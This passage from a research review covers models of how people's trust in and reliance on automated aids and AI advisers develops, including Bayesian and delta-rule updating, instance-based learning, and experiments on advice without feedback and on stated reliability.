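Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who steered simulated drones while checking the drones' photographs for threats. An automated detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, Guo and Yang first estimated typical parameter values from the other 38 people. They then used the model to predict that person's ratings from the first ten and one further rating every ten trials.

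Guo and Yang's model had a typical prediction error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for OPTIMo, both of which Guo and Yang had adapted to use only the detector's performance. OPTIMo normally learns from people's interventions as well, so this comparison didn't test its full version. When Guo and Yang's model received participants' ratings only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085. A system could therefore track a user's trust in real time without constantly asking for ratings or attaching sensors to the user.

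However, Guo and Yang didn't compare their model with a delta rule or with the simple prediction that trust will stay at its last reported value. That prediction might have done well, because many participants' trust changed little after the early trials. Strickland and colleagues tested only a Bayesian rule with equal weights, so their comparison doesn't directly rule out Guo and Yang's model, which uses unequal weights. But the order of outcomes still doesn't matter in that model, so it can't produce a recency effect either.

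Another difficulty with this model is that a large sum of *a* and *b* implies both that trust changes slowly and that ratings stay very close to their predicted value. Someone who learns quickly may therefore have a large fitted sum just because their ratings are steady. Strickland and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the noise separately.

### Do failures count for more than successes?

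Many researchers describe a negativity bias, in which failures affect trust more than successes do. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, trust rose by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points out of 100 after a correct recommendation from the memory aid and fell by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 after a wrong one, depending on the participant's own answers.

Much of this difference may be arithmetic. If an aid is right 80% of the time, there are four successes for every failure, so the average fall in trust must be four times the average rise for trust to stay level. The delta rule produces larger falls than rises even with the same learning rate for both outcomes. When the estimate is 0.75, a failure (0) is 0.75 away and a success (1) is 0.25 away, so a failure moves the estimate three times as far. In the memory experiment, the falls were 2.6 and 3.1 times the rises when the participant's own answers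 were the same. Average trust at the end was between 57 and 82, depending on the aid's reliability, so a plain delta rule would predict ratios of roughly this size.

One result fits this explanation less well. The rule predicts larger falls for people who trust the aid more, but the aid's reliability had no significant effect on the size of the changes. With only 75 people divided between three levels of reliability, the experiment could have missed such an effect.

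Comparing the weights in Guo and Yang's model is a better test, because the formula already accounts for the level of trust. They found that failures had a larger weight than successes for most participants. The pattern was less general in Chung and Yang (2024), *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, which used a similar drone task with 130 people and a detector that was right between 62% and 70% of the time. Failures had a larger weight on average (2.57, against 1.64 for successes), but this difference came from a minority with very low trust, for whom failures had a weight of 6.48 and successes 0.43. In the largest group, successes had slightly more weight than failures, at 2.21 against 1.88.

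*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people underestimate imperfect automation because they expect it to be flawless and its errors disappoint them. Chung and Yang's survey doesn't support this as an explanation for very low trust, because the people who trusted the detector least were also least likely to say beforehand that they expected near-perfect performance.

How much trust changes after correct or wrong advice also depends on the person's own answer. In the memory experiment, correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it led people to correct a mistake, but by 1.2 when they had already been right. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led people to give up a correct answer, and by 3.7 when they kept their answer. Strickland and colleagues' rules can't reproduce these differences because their only input is whether the aid was right.

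### People who don't follow the Bayesian pattern

Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three groups. *Bayesian decision makers* had ratings close to the model's predictions, *oscillators* had ratings that fluctuated widely, and *disbelievers* reported very low trust throughout. Chung and Yang found the same groups, with 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators.

Chung and Yang classed 70% of people in this experiment as "Bayesian", but the Bayesian rule was best for almost nobody in the ship task. The two results are compatible because Chung and Yang used the label for people with fairly high trust and small prediction errors, without checking whether another rule would have predicted their ratings better. They also refitted each person's parameters after every trial, using all of that person's ratings so far, which would produce small errors for many kinds of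 learner with steady ratings.

The fitted values suggest that these people changed their trust very little. For the average Bayesian decision maker, the starting values of *a* and *b* total about 360, while a hundred trials with a detector that is right 66% of the time add only about 210. With these values, predicted trust rises from 0.64 to 0.66 over the experiment.

The disbelievers' ratings were also close to the model's predictions, with a typical error of 0.064 compared with 0.057 for the Bayesian decision makers. The two groups differed mainly in how much they trusted the detector. The oscillators were the only group whose ratings the model failed to predict, with an error of 0.243. We can't tell from this whether their trust really fluctuated or they used the rating scale carelessly.

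Disbelievers followed the detector without checking in 18% of trials, compared with 42% for Bayesian decision makers. Their threat detection scores weren't significantly better, and they did worse at steering, which they had to interrupt to check.

Chung and Yang also tried to predict a person's group from seven personal characteristics, including extraversion, neuroticism and expectations of the technology. Their method correctly classified 70% of the people they had set aside for testing. Putting everyone in the largest group would also be correct for 70% of the whole sample, but it would never identify a disbeliever or an oscillator.

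### From estimates to trust and reliance

The ship-task comparison covers only estimates of reliability, not other reasons for trusting an aid, such as understanding how it works. The aid's errors were also unrelated to the features of the vessels. A doctor who knows that an algorithm does badly with certain symptoms needs separate estimates of its reliability for different symptoms, and may learn them differently.

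Strickland and colleagues also left out some plausible learning rules. None of the rules they tested had separate learning rates for successes and failures, so their comparison can't show whether failures affect people's judgements more than successes do. They did not test Hu and colleagues' model because it describes group averages. The students in the study had only one task to do, while operators with several may stop tracking an aid's performance when they are busy.

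A model that fits people's reliability estimates well may still predict their reliance badly. Strickland and colleagues didn't model whether students accepted the aid's advice. Hutchinson and colleagues found that estimates and acceptance diverged, so to predict acceptance, the two-kernel rule would need an output rule that accounts for this divergence.

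## Can reliance be explained without a trust variable?

*Instance-based learning* is a theory of how people use memories of their own past decisions to make new ones. It can predict how reliable a person thinks a system is and whether they will use it, without a separate trust variable. Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere introduced the theory in 2003 with a simulated water purification plant. *SpeedyIBL* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2021) sets out its current form and mentions later uses in cyber defence and phishing detection.

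Each memory, or instance, holds a situation, an action and an outcome. When a person faces a new choice, they recall what happened when they took each option in similar situations. They average those outcomes, giving more weight to the ones that come to mind easily, and take the option with the best average. The result becomes a new memory. The simple memory-sampling rules tested on the ship data describe only how people estimate reliability, whereas this theory also describes how they choose.

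### How memories become a choice

The formulas come from ACT-R, a *cognitive architecture*. This is a computer framework that simulates perception, memory and action with the same few mechanisms in every task. In ACT-R, the ease of recalling a memory depends on its *activation*:

Aᵢ = ln(Σⱼ tⱼ^(−d)) + MP × Σ Sim + noise

Here tⱼ is the time since the *j*-th occurrence of memory *i*, and *d* is the decay rate, usually 0.5. Activation falls over time and rises with each repetition, which adds a term to the first sum. Sim is the similarity between each feature of the remembered situation and the same feature of the present one, from 0 for an exact match to −1 for the greatest difference. MP, the mismatch penalty, is the weight given to these differences.

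Activation then determines each memory's share of the weight, Pᵢ, and the shares determine the blended value, V, of an option:

Pᵢ = e^(Aᵢ/τ) / Σₖ e^(Aₖ/τ)

V = Σᵢ Pᵢxᵢ

The outcome of memory *i* is xᵢ. The temperature τ sets how evenly the weight is spread across memories, and a low temperature gives most of it to the most active ones.

Suppose someone has to find a target in an aerial image. They can ask an automated assistant, which sometimes points the wrong way, or a human commander, whose help always leads to the target in 8 seconds. They have used the assistant three times, each time in a situation just like this one. The table uses *d* = 0.5 and τ = 1, with no noise.

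| Use of the assistant | Search time | Activation | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 trials ago, worked | 3 seconds | −1.10 | 18% |
| 4 trials ago, worked | 4 seconds | −0.69 | 27% |
| 1 trial ago, failed | 15 seconds | 0 | 55% |

The blended search time is 9.8 seconds, so this person asks the commander. If we blend successes and failures instead of search times, the estimated reliability is 45%, although the assistant worked two times out of three.

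If the person keeps asking the commander, all three memories fade, and the failure loses its advantage over the older successes. After eight more trials, the blended search time drops just below 8 seconds and the person tries the assistant again. Their estimate of its reliability has risen to 61% without any new evidence, whereas under the delta rule it would have stayed at its value after the failure.

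The weights depend heavily on the temperature. PyIBL, a program for building such models, sets the temperature by default to the noise setting multiplied by √2, according to its documentation, *Internals*. With a common noise setting of 0.25, that default would give the recent failure 84% of the weight instead of 55%.

### The search task

*Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation* (Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues, 2020) applied the theory to a real version of this task with 16 participants. In the first stage of each trial, participants chose to get help from either an automated assistant or a commander. The assistant immediately showed an arrow, which pointed to the target on 70% of trials. The commander's arrow was always right but took five seconds to appear. In the second stage, participants could follow the arrow or search on their own. The task therefore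 recorded separately whether people asked for automated help and whether they acted on it.

Before choosing, participants saw the age of the assistant's data, the number of sensors that had detected the target, or both. The assistant failed if its data were more than 24 hours old or came from only one sensor. Each participant did 143 trials in each of four conditions (age alone, number alone, both as text, both as a graphic) and then estimated how often the assistant had been right.

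Blaha and colleagues deliberately left trust out of their model. They regard trust as an attitude separate from the mechanisms of decision-making, and they wanted to see whether trust calibration would emerge from memory and choice. Their simulated users chose the aid with the shorter blended search time, then followed the assistant's arrow if they predicted from blended memories that it would be right. The simulated users started with three invented memories: a 3-second search with a working assistant, a 15-second search with a failing one, and an 8-second search with the commander. The researchers kept ACT-R's default settings rather than tuning them to the participants' data.

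The assistant worked about as often when people chose it as when simulated users did. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) report that it worked on 77% of the trials on which simulated users chose it with age as the only cue, 79% with number alone and 82% with both. It would work 70% of the time for someone who always chose it, and could work 100% of the time for someone who had both cues and had worked out the rule for its failures. The simulated users never worked out the rule, and even with both cues they chose the assistant on about half of the trials when it would fail.

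The model did less well in the two conditions with a single cue. There, people timed their choices of the commander better than the simulated users did, perhaps because people used what they had learned in other conditions.

In the second stage, people sometimes chose the assistant and then ignored its arrow. This was usually a mistake, since about three-quarters of the arrows they ignored were right. The simulated users made the same mistake, and about 70% of the arrows they ignored were right.

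The model also produced an estimate of the assistant's overall reliability, from a blend of memories that didn't specify any particular situation. Lebiere and colleagues report these averages:

| Estimated reliability | Age | Number | Both, as text | Both, as a graphic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 74% | 82% | 80% |
| Simulated users | 77% | 80% | 80% | 81% |

The true figure was 70%, so people and simulated users both overestimated it. The simulated users' estimates are close to the assistant's success rate on the trials where they chose to use it. This suggests that they overestimated because they tended to call the assistant when it was likely to work, and so remembered a higher success rate than its overall one. People's overestimates may likewise have been fair summaries of what they had seen, rather than signs of a favourable attitude.

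The similarity between the two rows is weaker evidence than it looks. A guess of 78% in every condition would have been within 4 points of each human average, while the simulated users were 6 points too high in the number condition. The model still got the general level right with default settings, which counts in its favor. But it matched a belief about reliability, and participants might also have had feelings about the assistant that this question didn't measure.

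### Attacks, training and support

Lebiere and colleagues went on to simulate what would happen if an attacker interfered with the assistant. They didn't test these predictions on people.

In one simulation, random extra failures cut the assistant's reliability from 70% to about 63%. In the age condition, simulated users then chose the commander on 40% of trials, up from 28%. When the researchers concentrated the extra failures in the first third of the trials, the figure reached 49%. Concentrating them in the middle third had about the same effect as spreading them out. Lebiere and colleagues conclude that early failures do more harm because trust has not yet built up. In a model without a trust variable, this has to mean that users have few good memories to set against the failures. The effect of early failures on estimates of reliability is less clear, because the paper's text reports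 a fall and its table shows a slight rise.

In another simulation, the commander became less reliable while the assistant's reliability stayed the same. In the age condition, use of the commander fell from 28% to 10%, and the simulated users' estimate of the assistant's reliability fell from 77% to 69%. They relied on the assistant more even though they rated it lower, because the alternative had become worse. Lee and Moray's model can also produce this pattern, since it compares trust with self-confidence, but a model in which reliance depends only on trust cannot.

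It may help to train people on a fuller display than the one they will use at work. Simulated users who first practised with both cues later made better use of the commander when they had only one. With only the age cue, the share of commander choices made when the assistant would have failed rose from about 47% to 65%. With only the number cue, it rose from about 49% to 74%.

Lebiere and colleagues propose building such a model into the automation and tuning it to each user's experience and decisions. The system could then limit the damage from an attack and adjust how much information it displays. In *Toward Adaptive Trust Management for Human-Automation Teaming*, Dong, Fang and colleagues (2022) planned a similar system for dispatchers of driverless metro trains, but had not yet tested their model on them. Participants in their planned experiment would rate their trust after every trial,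 and predicting those ratings would be a much harder test of the model than matching four averages.

### Is trust a cause or a by-product?

Lebiere and colleagues hold that calibration "does not require a specialized cognitive mechanism". On this view, what we call trust is a summary of remembered experience, and adding a trust variable to the model would explain nothing more. One advantage of this view is simplicity, since the same memory formulas already describe decisions unrelated to trust.

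Blaha and colleagues suggest that experience may be enough to reproduce the dynamics of human trust. Their experiment can't establish this, because they tried to hold culture, organisation and other outside influences constant. They acknowledge that these influences might matter more in less controlled settings.

The opposing view is that a model needs a separate variable to represent attitudes that exist before any use of a system or persist despite evidence against them. Some researchers have contributed to both approaches. Lebiere and Gonzalez, who helped create instance-based learning, also co-wrote *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Strategic Interaction* (Juvina, Lebiere and Gonzalez, 2015), which added a trust mechanism to explain how playing one game changes behaviour in the next.

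Collins, Juvina and Gluck (2016), in *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior*, tested that mechanism against models without it. They had 320 people play two rounds of games in which each player either cooperates or defects. In one game, the prisoner's dilemma, both players gain a point if both cooperate and lose a point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains four points and the cooperator loses four. Participants believed their partner was a person, but it was a program.

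The simulated players used instance-based learning to predict the partner's next move. They also kept two scores. The trust score rose when the partner cooperated and fell when it defected, and the score for the need to build trust rose when both players defected. These scores determined whether a player pursued joint gains, the partner's gains or an advantage over the partner.

The researchers published the model's predictions before comparing them with the human data. Across 16 conditions, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was 0.66. The best of five versions without trust scores reached 0.50 and fitted better than the full model in only four conditions. This is good evidence against those five versions, but each of them pursued a single fixed goal, so the full model's advantage may come from being able to change goals, whatever triggers the change. The result also may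 not carry over to automation, because a partner who can exploit you is quite different from an arrow on a screen.

The evidence on attitudes formed beforehand is mixed. In this experiment, people's general willingness to trust others didn't predict how often they cooperated, but in the loan task used by He and colleagues, a general tendency to trust automation did predict reliance.

There is better support for trust that goes beyond the evidence. People still tried cooperating from time to time when the partner kept exploiting them. A version of the model without the second score predicted fewer such attempts, and its overall correlation was 0.61. *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* (Collins and Juvina, 2021) reports a later experiment in which people divided points among three programmed partners who had been generous and then stopped. Participants reduced their trust in the partners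 they had favoured and tried to build trust with those they had distrusted. A memory model might do the same, though, because in the three-memory example the person goes back to the assistant simply because the memory of the failure fades.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) separates trust from belief for a more technical reason. In its model, a rational person gives the AI's evidence the same weight whatever they believe about the AI's ability. If trust were only that belief, researchers couldn't infer it from people's decisions. The model instead treats trust as a discount that people apply after working out what the evidence implies. This makes trust measurable within the model, but it doesn't show that people reason in two steps.

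### Predictions that would separate the two views

A memory model can imitate differences in initial attitude by giving people different starting memories, which is also how it can store instructions. But those memories have to fade, and with the settings of the three-memory example and one outcome on every trial, a starting memory has only about 0.5% of the weight after a hundred trials. A sceptic and an enthusiast who have seen the same hundred outcomes should therefore give nearly the same estimate. If a clear difference remained, it would favour something like the permanent expectation in Hu and colleagues' model.

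Everyone in such a test would have to see the outcomes whether or not they used the system, as in the ship task. Otherwise the difference could last because the sceptic avoided the system and so didn't see the outcomes.

A break in use would also help distinguish the memory model from Gao and Lee's model. Suppose people expect a system to be right 95% of the time, see it work twice and then fail, and stop using it for a while. In the memory model, their estimate drifts up towards 67%, the plain average of what they saw, if any starting memories carry little weight. In Gao and Lee's model, belief without new information drifts back towards its starting value, here 95%.

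The most direct test is whether adding trust ratings improves predictions of reliance in a model that already includes each person's full history of situations, choices and outcomes. If trust is only a by-product of that history, the ratings should add almost nothing. Collins and colleagues found that trust in the partner after the first game explained 10% of the variation in cooperation during the second. But they didn't control for what had happened in the first game, which could have produced both the trust and the later cooperation.

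## What do people learn when they never see whether the advice was right?

All the learning rules that Strickland and colleagues compared use whether the system was right as input. Participants in the ship task found this out after every vessel, but people who ask an AI assistant for advice often never do. They usually ask about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing a wrong answer. A change of diet or career may take years to show results, and a job application can fail for many reasons besides a chatbot's advice on the cover letter. Acting on the advice can also prevent people from learning whether it was right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, point out that a college that rejects an applicant will never see how that applicant would have done.

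Users can try to check an answer themselves, but chatbots seldom make this easy. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from real chatbot conversations. In 368,644 of them, a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. About 32% of the chatbot answers in these exchanges mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Users visibly questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers. That figure doesn't measure how often they verified an answer, because it includes replies such as "Are you sure?", which only ask the same system again. The records also leave out anything users looked up elsewhere, and may lack some links that users saw.

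### Assistants that are always right or always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people adjust to an assistant's accuracy with and without feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again. The adviser was usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. Depending on the participant's group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

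The table shows how many people switched to the language model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback after each answer | Model always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

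In Experiment 1, with 123 students, the switching rates for the always-right and never-right models differed by a statistically reliable amount. The rate for the half-right model didn't differ reliably from either. Experiment 2, with 128 students, found no reliable differences.

Because the first two experiments took place at different times, the third assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. With feedback, the gap between 67% and 21% was reliable (p < 0.001). Without it, the gap between 38% and 48% was not (p = 0.35), so we shouldn't conclude that people prefer a model that is always wrong. We also can't conclude that a good record had no effect, because with about 48 people in each of these two groups, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 20 percentage points either way. The evidence that feedback matters is much stronger, since the effect of the model's record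 was reliably larger with feedback than without it.

The fifth question in Experiment 3 was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Among students whose model had been right four times, the 67% who followed it therefore gave up a correct answer they had felt sure of. They had learned from feedback that the model was usually right, but this didn't help them notice when it was wrong.

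### Trust that starts high

Without feedback, in Experiment 2, there was no systematic change in how often people accepted the model's answer when it disagreed with them. With feedback, in Experiment 1, the share who did so fell over the first four conversations, from 77% to 54% for the model that was right half the time and from 56% to 35% for the one that was never right. Good advice had a less clear effect. Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants, and gave all 263 decision-makers feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% switched to GPT-5's answer and 50% to the human's. After four correct pieces of advice, the figure for GPT-5 was 90%, which wasn't a reliable increase.

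Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls when people see evidence of errors. A good record may still increase trust. The first conversations in Experiment 4 included more true advice than the last ones, which made an increase harder to detect. When the researchers compared conversations in which the model was equally likely to be right, a good record raised switching from 74% to 90%. They hadn't planned this comparison, and the result was only just significant.

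The high starting point may partly reflect persuasion rather than trust. In Experiment 3, half the participants saw only a single line giving the model's answer, instead of having a conversation. Among people who received feedback, about 30% of those who saw the single line followed the model's answer the first time it contradicted them, compared with 61% to 74% of those who had a conversation.

People without feedback still noticed some errors. When the model disagreed with them in the first four conversations of Experiment 2, 83% accepted the always-right model's answer and 53% accepted the never-right model's. Afterwards they also said the always-right model had made fewer errors. But they followed both models equally often on the fifth question. They seem to have rejected particular claims without becoming more wary of the model that made them.

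The students in the first three experiments earned nothing for correct answers and had only five short conversations, so people with more at stake or months of use might behave differently.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

A person who can't see whether advice was right can still see whether it agrees with their own answer. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people use this agreement to judge the adviser, and weight it by their confidence in their own answer. They take disagreement as strong evidence that the adviser is unreliable when they are sure of their answer, and as weaker evidence when they are guessing.

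In the first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which held more. They rated their confidence, heard advice from one of four virtual advisers, and then answered again. The advisers differed in accuracy and in how well their expressed confidence ("I think" or "I'm sure") matched that accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback. Both groups gave more weight to advisers who were more accurate or better calibrated.

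Agreement worked as a substitute here because the advisers' errors were unrelated to the participants' own. With two possible answers and unrelated errors, the agreement rate is:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Here *a* is the user's accuracy and *b* is the adviser's. The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong.

| User's accuracy | Agreement with an adviser who is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time |
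|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% |
| 70% | 66% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 46% |

If users treat the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy, they will underestimate a good adviser unless they are always right themselves. For a user who is right 70% of the time, the 30-point difference between these advisers shrinks to 12 points. The difference disappears for a user who is guessing, and the worse adviser seems better to a user whose misconception makes them wrong 70% of the time.

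Users could correct for their own errors by solving the equation for *b*:

b = (agreement + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

A user who is right 70% of the time and agrees with an adviser 66% of the time would correctly infer that the adviser is right 90% of the time. But if this user believes their own accuracy is 90%, they will estimate the adviser's at only 70%. Overconfidence can therefore make people distrust a good adviser even when their reasoning is otherwise sound.

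Shared errors cause the opposite problem. If an adviser is right 70% of the time and makes exactly the same mistakes as the user, the two will always agree, and the adviser will seem perfect. In later experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung linked the advisers' errors to the participants' own and found that trust was distorted in predictable ways when participants got no feedback.

Lu and Yin found that people also use agreement to judge machine-learning models. In their experiment, 301 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each made 30 speed-dating predictions, with advice from one of three models and no feedback. People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 profiles. Each model was right on 14 of these, but one matched the usual human answer on 40% of the 20, another on 70% and the third on 100%. People were uncertain about the last ten profiles, on which the three models gave the same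 advice.

Workers switched to the model's answer on these last profiles more often if it had agreed with them more earlier. The difference between the 40% and 100% models was about half a standard deviation. Workers also thought the more agreeable models were more accurate. But a model that always gives the usual human answer can't correct a common mistake. The model that agreed least was right on all six profiles that people usually got wrong, although it was also wrong on six that they usually got right.

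In a second experiment, with 466 workers, Lu and Yin revealed the model's accuracy on the first 20 profiles, either 50% or 80%. Reliance then depended mostly on that score and no longer on agreement. People therefore seem to use agreement mainly when they have no better evidence of the model's accuracy.

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students without feedback couldn't have judged a model's reliability by how often it agreed with them. For the first four conversations, the researchers chose two questions that each student had got right and two that the student had got wrong, and every model, including the always-right and never-right ones, agreed with the student on exactly two. The experiments are therefore a good test of whether people can learn from other signs of unreliability, such as weak arguments. Outside the laboratory, agreement may be more useful to people who know something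 about the subject.

The form of the advice can also reveal how much an adviser knows. Jones and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which people estimated the dates of historical events and received advice as a date with a range. Participants could learn something about the advisers without feedback, perhaps because a 900-year range shows that the adviser is unsure, and a date of 1450 for the US Constitution is obviously wrong. A chatbot's answer to a two-choice question offers fewer such clues, and it can come with a fluent explanation even when the answer is wrong.

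### Saying "I don't know"

Someone who can't judge whether an answer is right could also say "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less likely to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could ask for the model's answer in the first four experiments, and saw it automatically in the last.

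Experiments 2 to 4 also varied payment. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the average percentage of questions that people declined to answer or answered correctly.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
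| 1a | no | 36 | 6 | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | no | 44 | 3 | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | no | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| 2 | yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| 3 | no | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| 3 | yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 4 | no | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| 4 | yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

People with access to AI almost stopped saying they didn't know. They also gave fewer correct answers, so the AI must have replaced some answers that people would have got right on their own. In Experiment 2, average confidence without payment was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it.

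When AI was available, payment made people ask for advice less often and get more answers right, but it didn't reliably change AI's effect on how often they declined to answer. Relying on AI cost people a lot compared with the sums at stake. The rates in Experiment 3 imply that, under the payment rule, people would lose an average of about 3 cents over six questions without AI and 36 cents with it.

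Because the AI was almost always wrong, following it made people less accurate, and they often failed to detect its errors. But participants had no way of knowing how unreliable this AI was on these questions, and someone whose past experience with chatbots was good could reasonably have expected a useful answer. The drop in "I don't know" answers may therefore reflect sensible delegation to a tool people expected to be reliable, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't. When the researchers tried the questions on three stronger models, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

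Because of how the questions were chosen, the results also can't be used to estimate how often AI advice misleads people in everyday use. With an accurate AI, a similar drop in "I don't know" answers could be an improvement, because people would be giving correct answers instead. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested this case. They also don't know whether people answered because they trusted the AI, because having an answer available made committing to one seem less risky, or because fluent text kept them from noticing their own doubt.

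### What a model would need

When users never see whether the advice was right, a model of their trust needs something to replace the outcome in its learning rule (*x* in the delta rule). One option is *g*, the probability that the advice was right given the user's own answer.

If the advice agrees with the user: g = cr / [cr + (1 − c)(1 − r)]

If it disagrees: g = (1 − c)r / [(1 − c)r + c(1 − r)]

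In the formulas for *g*, *r* is the user's estimate of the adviser's reliability before the advice, and *c* is the user's confidence that their own answer is right. The formulas assume that there are two possible answers and that the user's and adviser's errors are unrelated. Suppose *r* is 0.70 and the learning rate α is 0.2. If the adviser disagrees with an answer that the user is 95% sure of, the estimate falls to 0.58. If the user is only 55% sure, it falls to 0.69. If the user has no idea (*c* = 0.5), it stays at 0.70 whatever the adviser says, so this user could follow the advice every day without learning anything about its quality.

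This rule fits Lu and Yin's results better than Jones and colleagues'. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, the always-right and never-right models each disagreed with students on two of four questions about which the students felt very confident. The rule correctly predicts that students would treat the two models alike, but it also predicts that they would come to trust both models less, and their reliance didn't fall. Perhaps the models persuaded many students, who then no longer remembered the conversation as a disagreement. The advice in Lu and Yin's experiments came without arguments, so it was less able to persuade people. A modeller could test this explanation by scoring agreement against the user's final answer instead of the first one.

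A model also has to record using a system and seeing its results as separate events. Gao and Lee's model allows for operators who get no information because they have switched the automation off, but people can rely on an AI assistant constantly and still get none. A model shouldn't count every answer that nobody has contradicted as a success. If it did, a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise an estimate from 0.80 to 0.98 after twenty uses, even if every answer was wrong. In Experiment 3, students who saw one-line hints without feedback didn't follow them more over the first four questions, although they had started low enough for an increase to show. Four questions are too few to show what happens after months of use.

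The output rule must also change to let the arguments in a particular answer affect the user's decision separately from the adviser's record, and to allow "I don't know" as a response. Under a simple rule, people would answer only when their confidence passes a threshold. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI lowers this threshold, but the rise in confidence from 30 to 76 could have put many people above an unchanged threshold. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare how often people decline to answer at the same level of confidence, with and without AI.

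## How can one model combine description and experience?

The learning rules for trust update on one outcome at a time, either a success or a failure. A statement such as "this system is 90% reliable" isn't an outcome, so a modeller has to decide where it enters the model. It could set the user's starting estimate, which experience then revises. It could remain a separate estimate that the user weighs against experience at every choice. Or it could raise the user's trust rating and leave their behaviour almost unchanged. These designs lead to different predictions about how long a description influences the user and whether it affects behaviour.

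### A description as imagined observations

The beta-binomial rule already represents a prior as imagined successes and failures, and a description can enter in the same way:

r = (nd + S) / (n + N)

Here *d* is the stated reliability, *n* is the number of observations the statement is worth to the user, and *S* is the number of successes in the *N* cases they have seen.

Suppose a user reads "90% reliable" and then sees the system get 12 of 20 cases right. If the statement counts as 10 observations, the estimate is 21/30, or 0.70. If it counts as 50, the estimate is 57/70, or 0.81. Someone who read no statement and started from a flat prior would estimate 13/22, or 0.59.

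After *n* cases, the estimate is halfway between the stated and the observed reliability. If the system continues to be right 60% of the time, a user who is 75% sure of their own answers will start to overrule it after about 10 cases if *n* is 10, and after about 50 if *n* is 50.

The delta rule has no equivalent of *n*. Its starting value can be 0.90, but with a learning rate of 0.1 that value keeps only 12% of its weight after 20 cases, however firmly the user believed the statement. The estimate would then be about 0.64 on average. A lower learning rate would make the statement's influence last longer, but it would also slow the user's response to the system's later performance.

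*Subjective integration of probabilistic information from experience and description* (Shlomi, 2014) gives some idea of how much weight people give a described observation. In its experiment, 162 students estimated the percentage of red chips in a bag from two samples of equal size. They drew one sample chip by chip, and a fictional character told them the percentage of red chips in the other. On average, they gave their own sample a weight of 0.60 and the described sample 0.40, so a described chip counted for about two-thirds as much as an experienced one. At that rate, "90% correct in 50 tests" would count as about 33 experienced observations, and the user who then saw 12 of 20 correct would estimate an accuracy of 0.79.

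How much a description counts relative to experience depends on its wording. In a second experiment with 101 students, a described chip counted for 0.43 of an experienced one when Mr. Rick gave a percentage and 0.79 when he gave the number of red chips. Students who trusted Mr. Rick less also gave more weight to their own draws, although they rated their trust only afterwards.

Individuals varied widely around these averages. In the first experiment, 65 students reliably favoured their own sample, 19 favoured the described one, and about half favoured neither. About a fifth of the answers fell outside the range between the two samples, which no weighted average can produce. Most stated accuracies come without a sample size, so users have to decide how much evidence supports them.

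Users also weigh a statement against what they already believe about such systems. In Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment, a stated accuracy 30 points higher raised workers' estimates by only 2.7 points in one comparison. Taken at face value, this result means that the statement had 9% of the weight and that earlier beliefs counted for about ten times as many observations as the statement did. But many workers may have based their estimates on the confidence scores instead.

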